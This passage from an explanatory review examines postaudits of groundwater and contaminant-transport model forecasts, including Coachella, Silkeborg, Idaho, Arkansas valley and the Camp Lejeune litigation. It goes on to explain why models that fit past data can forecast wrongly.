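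Until 1984, water levels near the ponds behaved as though less permeable layers partly sealed the aquifer, and a coefficient of about 0.02 fit them. In 1985 and 1986, the rising water filled as much as 400 feet of sediment that had been dry, and filling empty pores takes far more water than raising the pressure in full ones. No single coefficient could represent both periods, so Swain's value was not simply a mistake. The measurements up to 1974, including those that Swain kept for the final check, came from years when the water table was far from these dry layers. Konikow and Bredehoeft later used the valley as one of the case histories in their argument against validation.

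The rerun exposed other faults too. Simulated heads were too low near San Gorgonio Pass, where groundwater enters the valley, and in two canyons to the south. Swain had estimated the natural inflow from a drier period, whereas 1980 and 1983 were particularly wet. The southeastern boundary remained a problem for forecasting even after the repair, because measured heads are not available for future years. Reichard and Meadows recommended extending the model to the Salton Sea, the aquifer's true boundary.

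They also found that the Colorado River water, which is saltier than the valley's own groundwater, had reached some wells sooner than the model calculated. This was probably because the river water moved quickly through the uppermost part of the aquifer, while the single-layer model mixed it through the full depth, an error that a better storage coefficient could not fix.

### Better results in Denmark and South Australia

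*Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* examines a forecast made for a motorway at Silkeborg, Denmark. The forecast is the clearest success among these audits because it came close to the amount of pumping that the builders needed. It was easier than Anderson's in one important respect, because it depended much less on guesses about other people's behaviour. The builders chose the water level they wanted and the model calculated the pumping, whereas Anderson had to guess how much thousands of farmers would pump before calculating the water level.

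The model's underlying geology was nevertheless imperfect. When Kidmose and colleagues corrected it using the exposed slopes and recalibrated the model, the root mean square error for the record of heads over time fell from 2.38 to 1.79 metres. The mean error for long-term average heads at a larger set of wells rose slightly, from 1.13 to 1.29 metres. They then calibrated a further version that also used the pumping and drawdown recorded during construction. This version matched the construction period better but fitted the record of heads less closely, with an error of 2.26 metres.

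The calibrations also show that a forecast can succeed while parts of the model remain almost unknown. In two of the three, the 95 per cent range for the hydraulic conductivity of the glacial clay spanned at least 25 powers of ten, so the data contained practically no information about it. The range for horizontal flow through one of the sand layers was much narrower. At its widest, its upper limit was about three times its lower limit. The forecast probably succeeded because the pumping depended more on the sands than on the clay.

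Kidmose and colleagues concluded that the original model understated its uncertainty because the revised models had wider uncertainty. They did not base this finding on how often measured water levels fell outside the original ranges. One accurate forecast could not have settled the matter, since the measured level would fall inside the forecast range even if that range were too narrow. The range may matter as much as the central estimate to an engineer deciding how much spare pumping capacity to install.

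The South Australian Department for Environment and Water's *Uley South groundwater model* (2024) reports an even closer match, but it tests something different. Uley South is the main source of public water on the Eyre Peninsula, where officials were worried about falling water levels and rising salinity. The department had calibrated its model to more than 23,000 measurements taken from 103 wells between 1961 and 2017, with a root mean square error of 0.62 metres. Without recalibrating the model, the department found an error of 0.27 metres for 3,200 measurements taken from 53 wells between 2018 and 2023.

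The department supplied the model with metered pumping and updated recharge for the later years, and states that it did not compare old simulations with current conditions. The exercise therefore tests for model error but not scenario error. It is stronger evidence than a good calibration because the department did not adjust the parameters to fit the later heads, but it does not show that anyone in 2017 could have forecast the water levels of 2023.

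The later years may also have been an easy test. An outside reviewer noted that the calibration period covered highly variable weather and pumping rates from 2 to 7 million cubic metres a year. That breadth is a strength of the model, but if conditions after 2017 stayed within the same range, the later years did not test it against anything like the heavy recharge at Coachella.

The report also does not compare the model with a simple no-change forecast. It gives the later error as 0.88 per cent of the spread in measured heads, which implies a spread of about 31 metres. Much of that spread probably reflects permanent differences between high and low parts of the basin. Over six years, a forecast that left every well at its 2017 level might also have had a small percentage error. The department decided recalibration was unnecessary and recommended further audits, with recalibration only if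 they show a need.

Audits of decades-old forecasts remain scarce in the most recent literature. The 2026 system in *Predictors and Orchestrators* instead scores new forecasts as each week's observations arrive. It records each forecast's site, issue date and lead time, so hydrologists can see whether accuracy worsens or a bias develops at longer lead times. They can also check how often the forecasts correctly predict that a water level will cross a threshold. A language model coordinates the work, but ordinary code calculates the scores. It will be many years, however, before weekly scores can show whether a model can forecast decades ahead.

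### The six cases compared

| Case | Forecast or test | Outcome | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Arizona | Declines for 1965–74 | 73 ft too large on average in 77 wells; root mean square error 87 ft | Pumping error explains the bias; Konikow suspected the single layer and missing subsidence behind the scatter |
| Avra Valley, Arizona | 1972 forecast for 1985 | Wrong by 50–100 ft, in opposite directions in north and south | Total pumping about right, but in the wrong places |
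| Blue River Basin, Nebraska | 1965 forecast for 1982 | Declines roughly the right size, though too large | Low pumping estimate partly offset low storage and too little water from other sources |
| Upper Coachella Valley, California | 1978 model, rerun for 1979–86 | Reasonable at most wells until 1984, then far too large a rise near the ponds | Storage changed as dry sediment filled; fixed boundary failed |
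| Silkeborg, Denmark | Pumping needed during construction | Close to the actual volumes | Sound central estimate, understated uncertainty |
| Uley South, South Australia | Model run with recorded stresses for 2018–23 | Root mean square error 0.27 m | Low model error; no test of assumptions about future stresses |

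## Postaudits of contaminant forecasts

A model can simulate water levels accurately and still be wrong about where a contaminant goes. At Coachella, the simulated levels were reasonably close to those measured in most wells until 1984, but salty river water reached some wells sooner than the model calculated.

### Why plumes are harder to forecast than heads

A plume is the body of groundwater through which a contaminant has spread. Where water flows steadily in one direction, the concentration in the plume obeys

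R ∂C/∂t = D ∂²C/∂x² − v ∂C/∂x − λRC + W

C is the concentration at distance x and time t, and v is the average speed of the water. D sets how fast dispersion spreads the contaminant. R, the retardation factor, is the water's speed divided by the contaminant's, so with an R of 4 the contaminant moves at a quarter of the water's speed. R exceeds 1 if the chemical clings to the rock. λ is the rate of radioactive decay, and W is the rate at which new contaminant enters. *Evaluation of a Predictive Ground-Water Solute-Transport Model at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory* (Lewis and Goldstein, 1982) gives a fuller, two-dimensional version of the equation.

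Modellers usually know only one of these quantities, λ, accurately. The speed v depends on the effective porosity, the fraction of the aquifer's volume made up of connected pores. The flow equation does not contain this fraction, so two models can predict identical heads but different plume speeds. Lewis and Goldstein calculate that water would move about 17 per cent more slowly through an aquifer with an effective porosity of 12 per cent than through one with 10 per cent.

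Modellers usually calculate D as v times a length called the dispersivity. Lewis and Goldstein knew of no practical way to measure that length across a whole site, so modellers adjust it until the simulated plume resembles the mapped one. Estimating W often requires reconstructing decades of leaks and dumping from incomplete records.

Measured concentrations are also erratic. Heads in neighbouring wells are usually similar, but concentrations can differ a thousandfold if one well taps a fast channel and the next a patch of clay. Jones and Davis (2025), in *Rebuttal Report Regarding Tarawa Terrace Flow and Transport Model Post-Audit*, point out that a plume fills only a small part of an aquifer and that the concentration outside it is zero. A model that slightly misplaces the plume's edge can therefore have large errors at individual wells, even if the plume's general shape and timing are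 right. They were defending a model for plaintiffs in a lawsuit, but the point holds for any plume. An auditor can allow for it by judging the plume's shape and position as well as the concentrations, although this makes the test less exact.

### Idaho National Engineering Laboratory

In 1952 a nuclear research site in southeastern Idaho began discharging liquid waste into the ground, mostly through a disposal well at a chemical processing plant and ponds beside a group of test reactors. The waste contained chloride and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Both are good tracers because they hardly react with rock, so R is close to 1. Below the site lies the Snake River Plain aquifer, a stack of basalt lava flows and sediment in which water moves 5 to 20 feet a day, far faster than in most aquifers.

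The hydrologist J. B. Robertson completed a model of the waste in 1973. He treated the aquifer as a single layer, divided it into cells 4,200 feet wide and assumed an effective porosity of 10 per cent. To find the dispersivities, he compared simulated chloride plumes with maps for 1958 and 1969, and got the best match with 300 feet along the flow and 450 feet across it. Dispersion is normally stronger along the flow than across it, so the reversed values may mean that something else was pushing the plume sideways and the fitted dispersivity compensated for it.

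Robertson then ran the model forward under two sets of assumptions about waste disposal and the Big Lost River, which feeds the aquifer when it flows.

| | Disposal stops | Disposal continues | What happened by 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | None after 1973 | 1973 rates | More chloride through the well, less than assumed from the ponds; less tritium |
| Big Lost River | No recharge | Recharge in odd-numbered years | Three years of very high flow, then little or none from 1977 |

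The model predicted that the waste would be at or near the laboratory's southern boundary by 1980. That summer, contractors drilled eight wells near the boundary. Lewis and Goldstein found waste in only two of them, both 2 to 3 miles short of the boundary, and inferred that the plumes ended near these two wells. The fronts of the plumes were 1 to 3 miles behind their simulated positions, but the central parts of both plumes were close to the simulation. The real plumes were also wider than the simulated ones. The simulated chloride plume had a long lobe pointing south, towards a zone where Robertson believed the transmissivity was high, but the wells showed no sign of this lobe.

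Tritium had travelled about 7.6 miles from its sources, but the simulated front had advanced about 9.6 miles, an overestimate of roughly a quarter. A small error in the rock's assumed effective porosity could account for most of the difference. With an effective porosity of 12 per cent, the simulated front would have advanced about 8 miles.

The drilling also led Lewis and Goldstein to suspect that the Arco volcanic rift zone, a band of volcanic rock lying across the direction of flow near the boundary, obstructed the flow much more than the model allowed. Robertson's map already gave the zone a lower transmissivity than its surroundings, but molten rock may also have solidified in the fractures and sealed them. Such a barrier would divert water, which would explain why the plumes were shorter and wider than forecast.

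Lewis and Goldstein inferred the barrier indirectly, from the slope of the water table and the sideways spread of the plumes. A pumping test in one of the new wells gave a transmissivity of about 50 square feet a day, compared with at least 134,000 for the aquifer in general, but they thought the well might simply have hit the dense middle of a single lava flow.

They listed nine possible reasons for the differences between the simulated and mapped chloride plumes. The low river flow after 1977 and the increased chloride disposal would mainly have raised concentrations inside the plume, so they do little to explain why the front fell short. Another possible reason is that the waste, which was slightly denser than the groundwater, sank. The front may then have passed beneath wells too shallow to detect it, which would make the error smaller than it looks.

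Lewis and Goldstein also discussed a process that the model left out but that they thought was probably important. Chloride in a fracture seeps into the pores of the solid basalt beside it, which temporarily removes it from the moving water and slows the front.

They concluded that the assumed disposal and recharge, the assumed aquifer properties, or both were wrong. Rerunning the model with the recorded disposal and river flow could have distinguished between these possibilities, but they only compared the original maps with the new ones.

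### Whether a pessimistic forecast can fail

Lewis and Goldstein were not surprised that the forecast overshot. They attributed this partly to assumptions that leaned towards the worst case. If they are right, the overshoot may not count as a failure.

A best estimate is meant to be near the middle of the likely outcomes, so over many such forecasts about half should turn out too high. A pessimistic forecast is meant to be near the bad end, so the outcome should seldom be worse. If an official asks for a distance that the plume has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, about 95 plumes in a hundred should stop short of it. An auditor who averaged those hundred errors would find a large bias that was not the modeller's fault.

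The same feature makes it easy for a pessimistic forecast to pass an audit. A model that predicted waste 50 miles past the boundary would also have erred on the safe side, but it would have been useless. To judge whether a margin is sensible, an auditor needs to know how unlikely the modeller thought a worse outcome was. Lewis and Goldstein give no such probability for Robertson's forecast, so nobody can tell from their audit whether a 2-mile margin was about right or far too wide.

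"Worst case" is also a doubtful description of this forecast. One set of assumptions had disposal stopping in 1973, the mildest assumption available. The other held disposal at 1973 rates, but the laboratory then put more chloride than that down the well. Some choices did make the forecast more pessimistic, such as ignoring vertical mixing, which would have diluted the plume at a distance. But a forecast that combines mild and severe assumptions is not a worst case. If the rift zone held the waste back, the waste travelled less far than forecast because the modeller had misjudged a feature of the rock. If the modeller had instead missed a fast channel, the waste would have travelled farther than forecast.

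The overshoot did the laboratory little harm. It had a few monitoring wells in place before the waste arrived, whereas an undershoot could have let contaminated water cross the boundary undetected. Preferring an overshoot makes sense only when an undershoot would be much worse. When a forecast determines how much money one party owes another, an error in either direction hurts one of them, so only a best estimate with a range that reflects its uncertainty is fair to both.

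### Arkansas River valley, Colorado

The Arkansas River forecast also predicted more contamination than occurred, but deliberate pessimism could not explain the error. The contaminant was salt. Farmers in the valley irrigate with river water and groundwater. Crops take up the water and leave most of the salt behind, so the water that drains back to the aquifer and the river is saltier. In 1974 Konikow and Bredehoeft published a model of this cycle for a stretch of the valley in southeastern Colorado, calibrated on about one year of measurements from 1971 and 1972. It forecast that the groundwater would keep getting saltier if irrigation continued unchanged.

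Konikow and Mark Person had the area sampled again in 1982 and found no significant long-term rise. In *Assessment of Long-Term Salinity Changes in an Irrigated Stream-Aquifer System* (1985), they traced the error largely to the short calibration period. When they recalibrated the model on the longer record, it no longer produced the steady increase.

A single year is a poor guide because salinity fluctuates with river flow and the weather. Suppose it varies between 2,000 and 2,400 milligrams per litre over several years, with no trend. A modeller who collects data in a year when it rises by 60 will fit a model in which salt is accumulating. The model may fit that year very well, but over ten years it will predict an increase of 600 that does not occur.

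This forecast covered a period about ten times as long as its calibration record, which breaks the rule of thumb that a forecast should extend no further than the record. Robertson used a record of about 20 years of waste disposal to forecast 7 years ahead, to 1980, and his plumes were at least roughly right. Two cases are too few to establish the rule. The recalibrated Colorado model is not evidence for it either, because Konikow and Person had fitted that version to the data that showed the first one to be wrong.

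### An ammunition plant's pumping system

Engineers can also use a forecast to design a system, and they then need to know only whether the system will work. Andersen and Lu (2003), in *A post audit of a model-designed ground water extraction system*, examined a clean-up at a military ammunition facility. Engineers had used a groundwater model to plan a system that would pump contaminated water out through wells, treat it and inject it back into the ground. The wells had to contain the plume by drawing in all the water from a specified area so that none escaped downstream.

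About a year after the system started, water levels showed that it had achieved containment over the required area, but they had changed less than the model predicted, particularly in the deeper parts of the aquifer. Andersen and Lu worked out what changes would make the model match the measured levels and concluded that the original hydraulic properties were wrong by a factor of two to five. They suggested that the modellers may have given too little weight to data from the deeper zones and may have applied the results of a pumping test to a much larger volume of rock than the test had affected.

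An error of that size could easily have ruined the design. In the simplest case, a well pumping at a rate Q draws in a strip of water whose width, far upstream, is

width = Q / (T × slope)

where the slope is that of the water table before pumping. With a Q of 1,000 cubic metres a day, a transmissivity of 500 square metres a day and a slope of 0.002, the strip is 1,000 metres wide. If the true transmissivity is 1,000, the strip is only 500 metres wide, and at 2,500 it is 200 metres. Smaller changes in water level than predicted suggest an error in this direction, since a more transmissive aquifer responds less to the same pumping.

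The real system worked anyway, perhaps because the engineers had allowed for more pumping than they needed, or because the worst errors lay in deep zones that mattered little for containment. Andersen and Lu simulated the captured area with both the original and the corrected properties, and judged that the model had helped the design despite its errors. Their verdict resembles the one on the Silkeborg motorway, but it rests on only one year of water levels, which show the direction of flow. Measuring the contaminant over a longer period would test more directly whether it stayed within the captured area.

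### Camp Lejeune, North Carolina

The most contested audit of a contaminant model concerns past contamination at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base where tap water contained industrial solvents for decades. A 2022 law lets people sue the US government if they were exposed to the water for at least 30 days between August 1953 and the end of 1987. By August 2026, they had filed 3,773 lawsuits and about 408,500 separate claims with the Navy, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026) by the Plaintiffs' Leadership Group and the United States.

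The courts need to know how much solvent was in the water, but nobody measured it before 1982. The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), a federal health agency, had built models to reconstruct the earlier concentrations for its own studies of disease. The plaintiffs rely on these models, so the government's lawyers are now disputing them.

The audit covers the model of Tarawa Terrace, a housing area on the base. A dry cleaner across the road, ABC One-Hour Cleaners, had released the solvent tetrachloroethylene (PCE) into the ground, and the plume reached wells that supplied the houses. The model has seven layers and cells 50 feet wide. In the model, 1,200 grams of PCE a day enter the ground at a single cell from January 1953, and the simulation ends in 1994.

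Bell Legal Group, a plaintiffs' law firm, commissioned the audit, which appeared in October 2024. Jones and Davis (2024), in *Tarawa Terrace Flow and Transport Model Post-Audit*, extended the simulation to 2008 and compared it with PCE measurements from 37 monitoring wells on 12 dates. They added rainfall from three nearby gauges and pumping from the site's cleanup wells, and left the model's other properties unchanged. Like the test at Uley South, this checks for model error without requiring a guess about future stresses.

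The model's errors averaged 21 micrograms per litre too high. Ignoring direction, the average error was 334. The US limit for PCE in drinking water is 5. Jones and Davis called the errors "remarkably well balanced" and took the small average as a sign of a good overall fit. But two wells with errors of +355 and −313 would give the same two averages. One underestimate of 5,000 can also offset fifty overestimates of 100, and some measured concentrations were above 5,000.

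Jones and Davis attributed the largest errors to seven wells with anomalous measurements. At one well, the concentration rose from 280 in January 2002 to 6,900 three months later, and in later years it alternated between zero and more than 1,000. No model of this kind could reproduce such jumps, and sampling errors may well have caused some of them.

The mismatches at other wells on the list are harder to attribute to the data. In well C5, every measurement from 1997 to 2008 was below 5 micrograms per litre, while the model calculated a fall from about 1,320 to 540. Eleven years of consistent readings do not look like sampling error. More probably, the plume bypassed the well through channels that the model does not contain, a possibility that Jones and Davis acknowledge. Omitting such channels is an ordinary limitation of a plume model, but the resulting mismatch is still model error rather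 than data error.

They also noted that the simulated and measured concentrations generally drew closer over time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the plume was fading. At one well, the simulated concentration dropped from about 1,090 in 1997 to 140 in 2008. When concentrations fall that far, the errors in micrograms shrink too, even if the percentage error stays the same.

#### The government's objections and the rebuttal

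The US Department of Justice hired Alexandros Spiliotopoulos, a hydrogeologist at the consulting firm S.S. Papadopulos & Associates, who criticised both the model and the audit in a December 2024 report. According to Jones and Davis, his objections to the audit were that the simulated concentrations were too high overall, that many were well above zero where measurements found nothing, and that most of the comparison covered a small part of the plume. He also found mistakes in the audit. The audited version stopped the release of PCE at the end of 1983, a year earlier than ATSDR's model did. It simulated one clean-up well at half its recorded pumping rate for several months of 2004. A rounding error turned every simulated concentration below about 17 micrograms per litre into zero.

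Bell Legal Group also commissioned the January 2025 rebuttal, in which Jones and Davis accepted all three corrections and reran the model. The average error rose from 21 to 48 micrograms per litre, and 5 of the 37 wells moved into a worse category of error. Nearly all of the change came from the missing year of PCE, which was only about 3 per cent of the total release but was the most recent and had had the least time to disperse. Jones and Davis described the corrections as minor and kept their conclusion. The corrected average is still small compared with the typical error at a well, but it more than doubled, in the direction that Spiliotopoulos had alleged.

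The two sides also disagreed about what would count as a good fit. ATSDR had originally aimed to match each measured concentration to within half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three in either direction. Spiliotopoulos applied the same range to the audit, and many comparisons fell outside it. Jones and Davis replied that the range was arbitrary. They noted that 53 per cent of the comparisons in ATSDR's own calibration had missed it, and they could cite an expert panel that had advised the agency in 2009 not to set such targets. One panel member, Leonard Konikow, who had audited the Arizona forecast, called the targets a "red herring".

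They are probably right that no general standard exists. But in their own reports they do not say how much error they would have judged a failure, or compare the model with a simple baseline, such as assuming that each well stays at its first measured concentration. Without either, their judgment that the model had a "good overall fit" is a matter of opinion.

Their best argument is that errors at single points matter less for the model's purpose, because the treatment plant mixed water from several wells that drew on a large part of the aquifer. Those errors would partly average out before the water reached a tap. This is plausible, but an average over monitoring wells is not the same as the mixture the supply wells pumped, and a general tendency to overestimate would not average out.

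The audit also tests the wrong years for the lawsuits. It covers 1995 to 2008, when the supply wells were off and the release of PCE had ended, but the claims concern 1953 to 1987, when the wells were pulling the plume towards them. An important question is when PCE first reached the main contaminated supply well, which depends on when the release began and on the retardation factor. Remy Hennet, another expert for the government, puts the arrival of elevated concentrations in the 1970s. Spiliotopoulos calculated a retardation factor of 4.3 from measurements at the site, above the range that ATSDR had considered. By the late 1990s the plume had been spreading for some 40 years, so an early and a late arrival might have left similar concentrations.

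#### What the court has decided

The government asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina to exclude Jones and Davis's evidence. The court refused in its *Order* (2025) of 12 December 2025, but did not decide whether their audit was correct. The judges reasoned that the objections were aimed mainly at the ATSDR model and its input data, and that such objections affect how much weight the audit deserves, not whether it is admissible. They added that changing the model's inputs would have defeated the purpose of an audit. They admitted most of the government experts' evidence on similar grounds.

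The government had also asked the judges to bar the use of the models to estimate any individual's exposure. This request was consistent with a 2009 National Research Council review, which had concluded that the Tarawa Terrace results could give only a general idea of the timing and size of the exposure and should not be applied to individuals. The council noted that no measurements existed to check the results for the first 30 years. ATSDR itself had told residents that its models could estimate monthly concentrations but not daily ones.

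Konikow, now an expert for the plaintiffs, took a more favourable view and considered the monthly averages accurate enough for health professionals to estimate past exposure on an "as likely as not" basis. This is consistent with his and Bredehoeft's argument that groundwater models cannot be validated, since he was defending a particular use of the results and not the truth of the model. The judges pointed out that Jones and Davis had made the much weaker claim that the model was reliable for general trends in how the contamination moved.

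The court denied the government's request as premature but left it free to raise the request again. It declined to find that the models were irrelevant to individual exposure, or that they were sufficient to prove such exposure in any given case. The judges expected that some of the estimated concentrations might prove reliable and others not, depending on the period and the data behind them.

In further orders in June 2026, the judges held that the 2022 law does not relax the usual rules for admitting expert evidence, but those orders dealt with whether the water caused particular diseases (Mealey's, *Camp Lejeune Orders Set Standards For Experts, Allow Some Offset Of Damages*, 2026). The first trial ended in late October with no date set for a decision (Weston, *First Camp Lejeune Justice Act trial ends as deadline for global settlement framework approaches*, 2026). On 4 November the ruling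 was still pending, and a judge had agreed to let the scientific evidence carry over to a second trial due to begin five days later (Weston, *Camp Lejeune litigation gains momentum as judge allows evidence from first trial in second case*, 2026).

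## Why a model that fits the past can forecast wrongly

After some adjustment, Anderson's Arizona model reproduced 41 years of falling water levels, yet its forecast for the next ten years was badly wrong. Swain's Coachella model even matched six years of measurements that he had not used to fit it. A good match with past water levels is weak evidence for a forecast, because models that describe the aquifer differently can reproduce the same past levels.

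### One set of water levels, two models

Picture a strip of aquifer 4,000 m wide between two parallel rivers that stand at the same level. Rain soaks in evenly and drains sideways to the rivers, so the water table forms a low mound, highest along the middle. With steady recharge and no pumping, the flow equation reduces to T d²h/dx² = −R, and its solution is

h = R x (L − x) / 2T

where h is the height of the water table above the rivers, x is the distance from one river and L is the distance between the two. In the middle, where x is L/2, the height is RL²/8T.

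One modeller estimates that 0.0005 m of rain a day reaches the aquifer (R) and that the transmissivity (T) is 500 m²/day. Another puts both figures twice as high. Both calculate a mound 2 m high, so both models fit if that is the measured height. Drilling more observation wells would not show which model is right, because R and T enter the formula only as the ratio R/T, and the two models therefore give the same head at every point between the rivers.

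A city then drills a line of wells along the middle and pumps 1 cubic metre a day from each metre of the line, so Q is 1 m²/day. Half the water comes from each side, so by Darcy's law the head at the wells falls by QL/4T.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge (R) | 0.0005 m/day | 0.001 m/day |
| Transmissivity (T) | 500 m²/day | 1,000 m²/day |
| Height of the mound before pumping | 2 m | 2 m |
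| Decline at the wells | 2 m | 1 m |
| Flow to each river before pumping, per km of bank | 1,000 m³/day | 2,000 m³/day |
| Flow to each river with pumping, per km of bank | 500 m³/day | 1,500 m³/day |

The declines predicted by the two models now differ by a factor of two. If the city tripled its pumping, even the direction of flow at the riverbank would differ, with the rivers losing water to the aquifer in model A but still gaining water from it in model B.

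A longer record of water levels may not distinguish the two models. If nobody is pumping, doubling S along with T and R leaves the flow equation unchanged, so the models could predict the same water levels through any sequence of wet and dry years. To tell them apart, a hydrologist has to measure a flow. One option is to gauge the seepage into the rivers, which differs between the models by 1,000 m³/day per kilometre. Another is to use a record of metered pumping, because the same pumping lowers the head twice as far in model A. If the pumping figures are rough estimates, this second check is rough too.

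Other kinds of measurement can also distinguish between models that fit the same heads. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, reviewed 59 studies that had used more than one conceptual model. In one of them, by Castro and Goblet, all the models performed well against measured heads, but only one was consistent with measurements of helium-4, a gas whose concentration in groundwater serves as a tracer. More data can still fail to identify the best model if they are the wrong kind. At an experimental trench at Las Cruces, New Mexico, five teams built different models of water and chemicals moving through the soil, and none was clearly better than the others on several measures of performance.

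Konikow and Bredehoeft made this nonuniqueness part of their case against validation.

### A boundary too far away to see

Both modellers of the strip aquifer know where the rivers are, but a modeller can also leave out a feature that has not yet affected any measurement. If S is 0.1 and T is 500 m²/day, a boundary 10 km from the wells takes about 20,000 days, or 55 years, to affect measurements there, by the estimate of response time used for audits, L²S/T.

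Suppose a long line of wells pumps steadily and the aquifer ends at a wall of granite 10 km to one side. No water can arrive from beyond the wall, so the head at the wells will eventually fall faster than it would in an endless aquifer. Hydrologists calculate the effect by treating the wall as a mirror, with an imaginary second line of wells 10 km behind it. The wall adds about 0.03 per cent to the decline at the wells after ten years, 9 per cent after 55 years and 19 per cent after a century.

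If the head at the wells fell by 10 m in the first ten years, the wall would account for 3 mm of it. Ordinary measurement errors would hide so small an effect, so neither a modeller nor a calibration program could detect the wall from the record. Models with and without the wall would fit that record equally well, but their forecasts would differ by about a fifth over a hundred years.

An observation well beside the granite would be more useful, because the water level there would fall about 1 m in ten years with the granite and 0.5 m without it. But a hydrologist would have to suspect a boundary before drilling there, and could then look for the granite directly, by mapping or geophysics, without waiting for water levels to respond.

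Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, endorsed the rule of thumb that a forecast should cover no more years than its calibration record. Ten years of records would therefore allow a forecast to the end of year 20. The rule works for the granite wall, which would add less than 1 per cent to the decline by then.

The rule does not prevent bad forecasts when the stresses change. If the Coachella water agencies had begun their heaviest recharge just after the calibration period, the model could have failed almost immediately.

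For nuclear waste, the rule is almost impossible to satisfy. Bredehoeft proposed observing a repository for perhaps 300 to 1,000 years before closing it. That would give modellers a much longer history to match and leave the waste retrievable if the model proved wrong. But by his rule, even 300 years of observation would support a forecast of only about 300 years, and regulators ask for about 10,000.

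### An exercise with a known answer

Hydrologists can seldom tell whether a poor forecast came from nonuniqueness, a hidden feature or careless fitting, because they never see the true aquifer. In 1988 the hydrologist David Freyberg reported a class exercise that avoided this problem by using an invented aquifer, for which the correct forecast was known. Graduate students calibrated models of the aquifer by trial and error, then forecast the heads in pumping wells after a change to a river. The students whose models fitted the data best did not make the best forecasts, and forecast quality was unrelated to how well a model was calibrated.

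Hunt, Fienen and White (2020), in *Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" after 30 years*, rebuilt the invented aquifer to test whether modern software would have overcome the difficulties the students had in the 1988 exercise. With head measurements alone, the problem still had no unique solution. When they added one flow measurement, the software overcame those difficulties, much as a gauge on the riverbank would distinguish model A from model B.

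The model that best fit the measurements did not give the best forecasts. Hunt and colleagues blamed overfitting, which happens when a model has enough adjustable parameters to reproduce both the behaviour of the aquifer and the errors in the measurements.

Suppose that, in the strip aquifer, model A is correct and the modeller knows the recharge. The true heads are 1.5 m at a well 1,000 m from one river and 2.0 m at a well in the middle, but small errors make the measurements 1.6 m and 1.9 m. A modeller who assumes the same transmissivity everywhere gets a best fit of about 504 m²/day, and this model misses both measurements by roughly 10 cm. A colleague fits one transmissivity for the outer parts of the strip (469 m²/day) and another for the inner part (833 m²/day), and this second model matches both measurements exactly.

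The city's wells will lower the head by 2 m. The model with the imperfect fit forecasts a drop of 1.98 m, and the model with the perfect fit forecasts 1.67 m. The extra parameter turned a 10 cm error in each measurement into a 33 cm error in the forecast.

Calibration programs make this mistake easy. *Groundwater modeling fantasies*, an editorial in a hydrology journal, says that such programs will supply as many parameter values as the modeller wants, whether or not the values are useful. The editorial also criticizes the assumption that models with more parameters must be better.

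Simple models are no safer. In the repeated exercise, the model with a single zone of conductivity was too simple, and only three of its six forecasts fell within its calculated uncertainty range. For the models with many parameters, all six did. The best forecasts came from a model in which conductivity could vary from place to place, but Hunt and colleagues kept it close to what a geologist would consider plausible. This geological knowledge helped constrain the model where the data could not.

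This evidence is encouraging for modellers, but the exercise made their task easier. Many of the aquifer's properties were known from the start, and the true model was of the same general type as those the software was fitting. The exercise tests how well people estimate parameters and judge their uncertainty. It provides much less evidence about what happens when the conceptual model leaves out a river, a clay layer or a sealed fracture zone.

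### Surprise

Bredehoeft thought this last kind of error was the main danger. In 2003 he warned that modellers can often calibrate a wrong or incomplete conceptual model adequately by giving its parameters false values that make up for the mistake. For example, a modeller who leaves out water released by compacting clay can still obtain the right decline in head by setting the storage coefficient too high. This works only as long as the clay keeps releasing water in the same proportion.

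Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, used "surprise" to mean new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model, and compared it to a paradigm shift. Finding that a supposedly sealed aquifer takes in rainwater would be a surprise in this sense, but a revised estimate of transmissivity would not.

He estimated that surprises occur in 20 to 30 per cent of model analyses. He saw no ready remedy except to collect as much data as feasible, by several different methods, and to stay willing to change the conceptual model, the choice of which he considered ultimately subjective. He concluded that models carry an uncertainty which people often fail to recognise and which grows with the length of the forecast, but he did not conclude that models are useless.

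Voss (2005), in *The future of hydrogeology*, an editor's preface to the journal issue that contained Bredehoeft's paper, points out that hydrologists usually choose and calibrate a model using all their data. If new data then show that the model is wrong, they alter it until it fits those too, and again have no data left to check it against. The recalibrated Arkansas valley model was in this position.

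#### How much weight the 20–30 per cent can bear

Voss rounded the estimate to "roughly 25%", but the evidence is too thin to treat that figure as the chance that a given model rests on the wrong conceptual model. The abstract of *The conceptualization model problem* attributes the range to "limited empirical data", without giving the number of cases or a rule for counting them. According to Enemark and colleagues, Bredehoeft identified surprises that postaudits had revealed. His references include the audits of central Arizona, the Blue River Basin, Coachella, the Arkansas valley and the Idaho laboratory.

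If 5 analyses in a random sample of 20 had produced a surprise, the observed rate would be 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 49 per cent. Narrowing that interval to 20–30 per cent would require nearly 300 analyses, far more than the few audits available. The range of 20–30 per cent is therefore too narrow to be a margin of sampling error, and more likely reflects doubt about which cases to count.

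The audited models were not a random sample either. Visible failures attract attention, which would make 25 per cent too high an estimate of how often the conceptual model is wrong. But people discover surprises only if they keep collecting data, and for most models they don't. Some of the models that never produced a surprise must also have wrong conceptual models, so the estimate could instead be too low.

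The definition of a surprise matters at least as much, since it can change the count from one in five to four in five. A strict judge would probably count only the Blue River Basin. A generous judge would add central Arizona and Idaho, where the auditors only suspected a missing process or barrier. The same judge might add Coachella, if they treated the change in storage as a misunderstanding of the aquifer rather than a wrong parameter. Neither would count the Arkansas valley, where the understanding of the salt cycle held up.

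The estimate also does not specify a time period. The longer people observe an aquifer, the more chances they have to be surprised. If a surprise were equally likely every year, and the chance of at least one reached 25 per cent after 20 years, that chance would be about 13 per cent after 10 years and 51 per cent after 50. A real aquifer may not behave so regularly, but a single percentage for all "model analyses" cannot be right for both a 5-year forecast and a 50-year one.

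These objections still allow the more modest conclusion that competent hydrologists have chosen the wrong conceptual model often enough that nobody should treat the possibility as remote. The figure of 20–30 per cent is an expert's rough summary of some well-studied cases, so planners should not use it in calculations as a measured failure rate.

### Weighting several conceptual models

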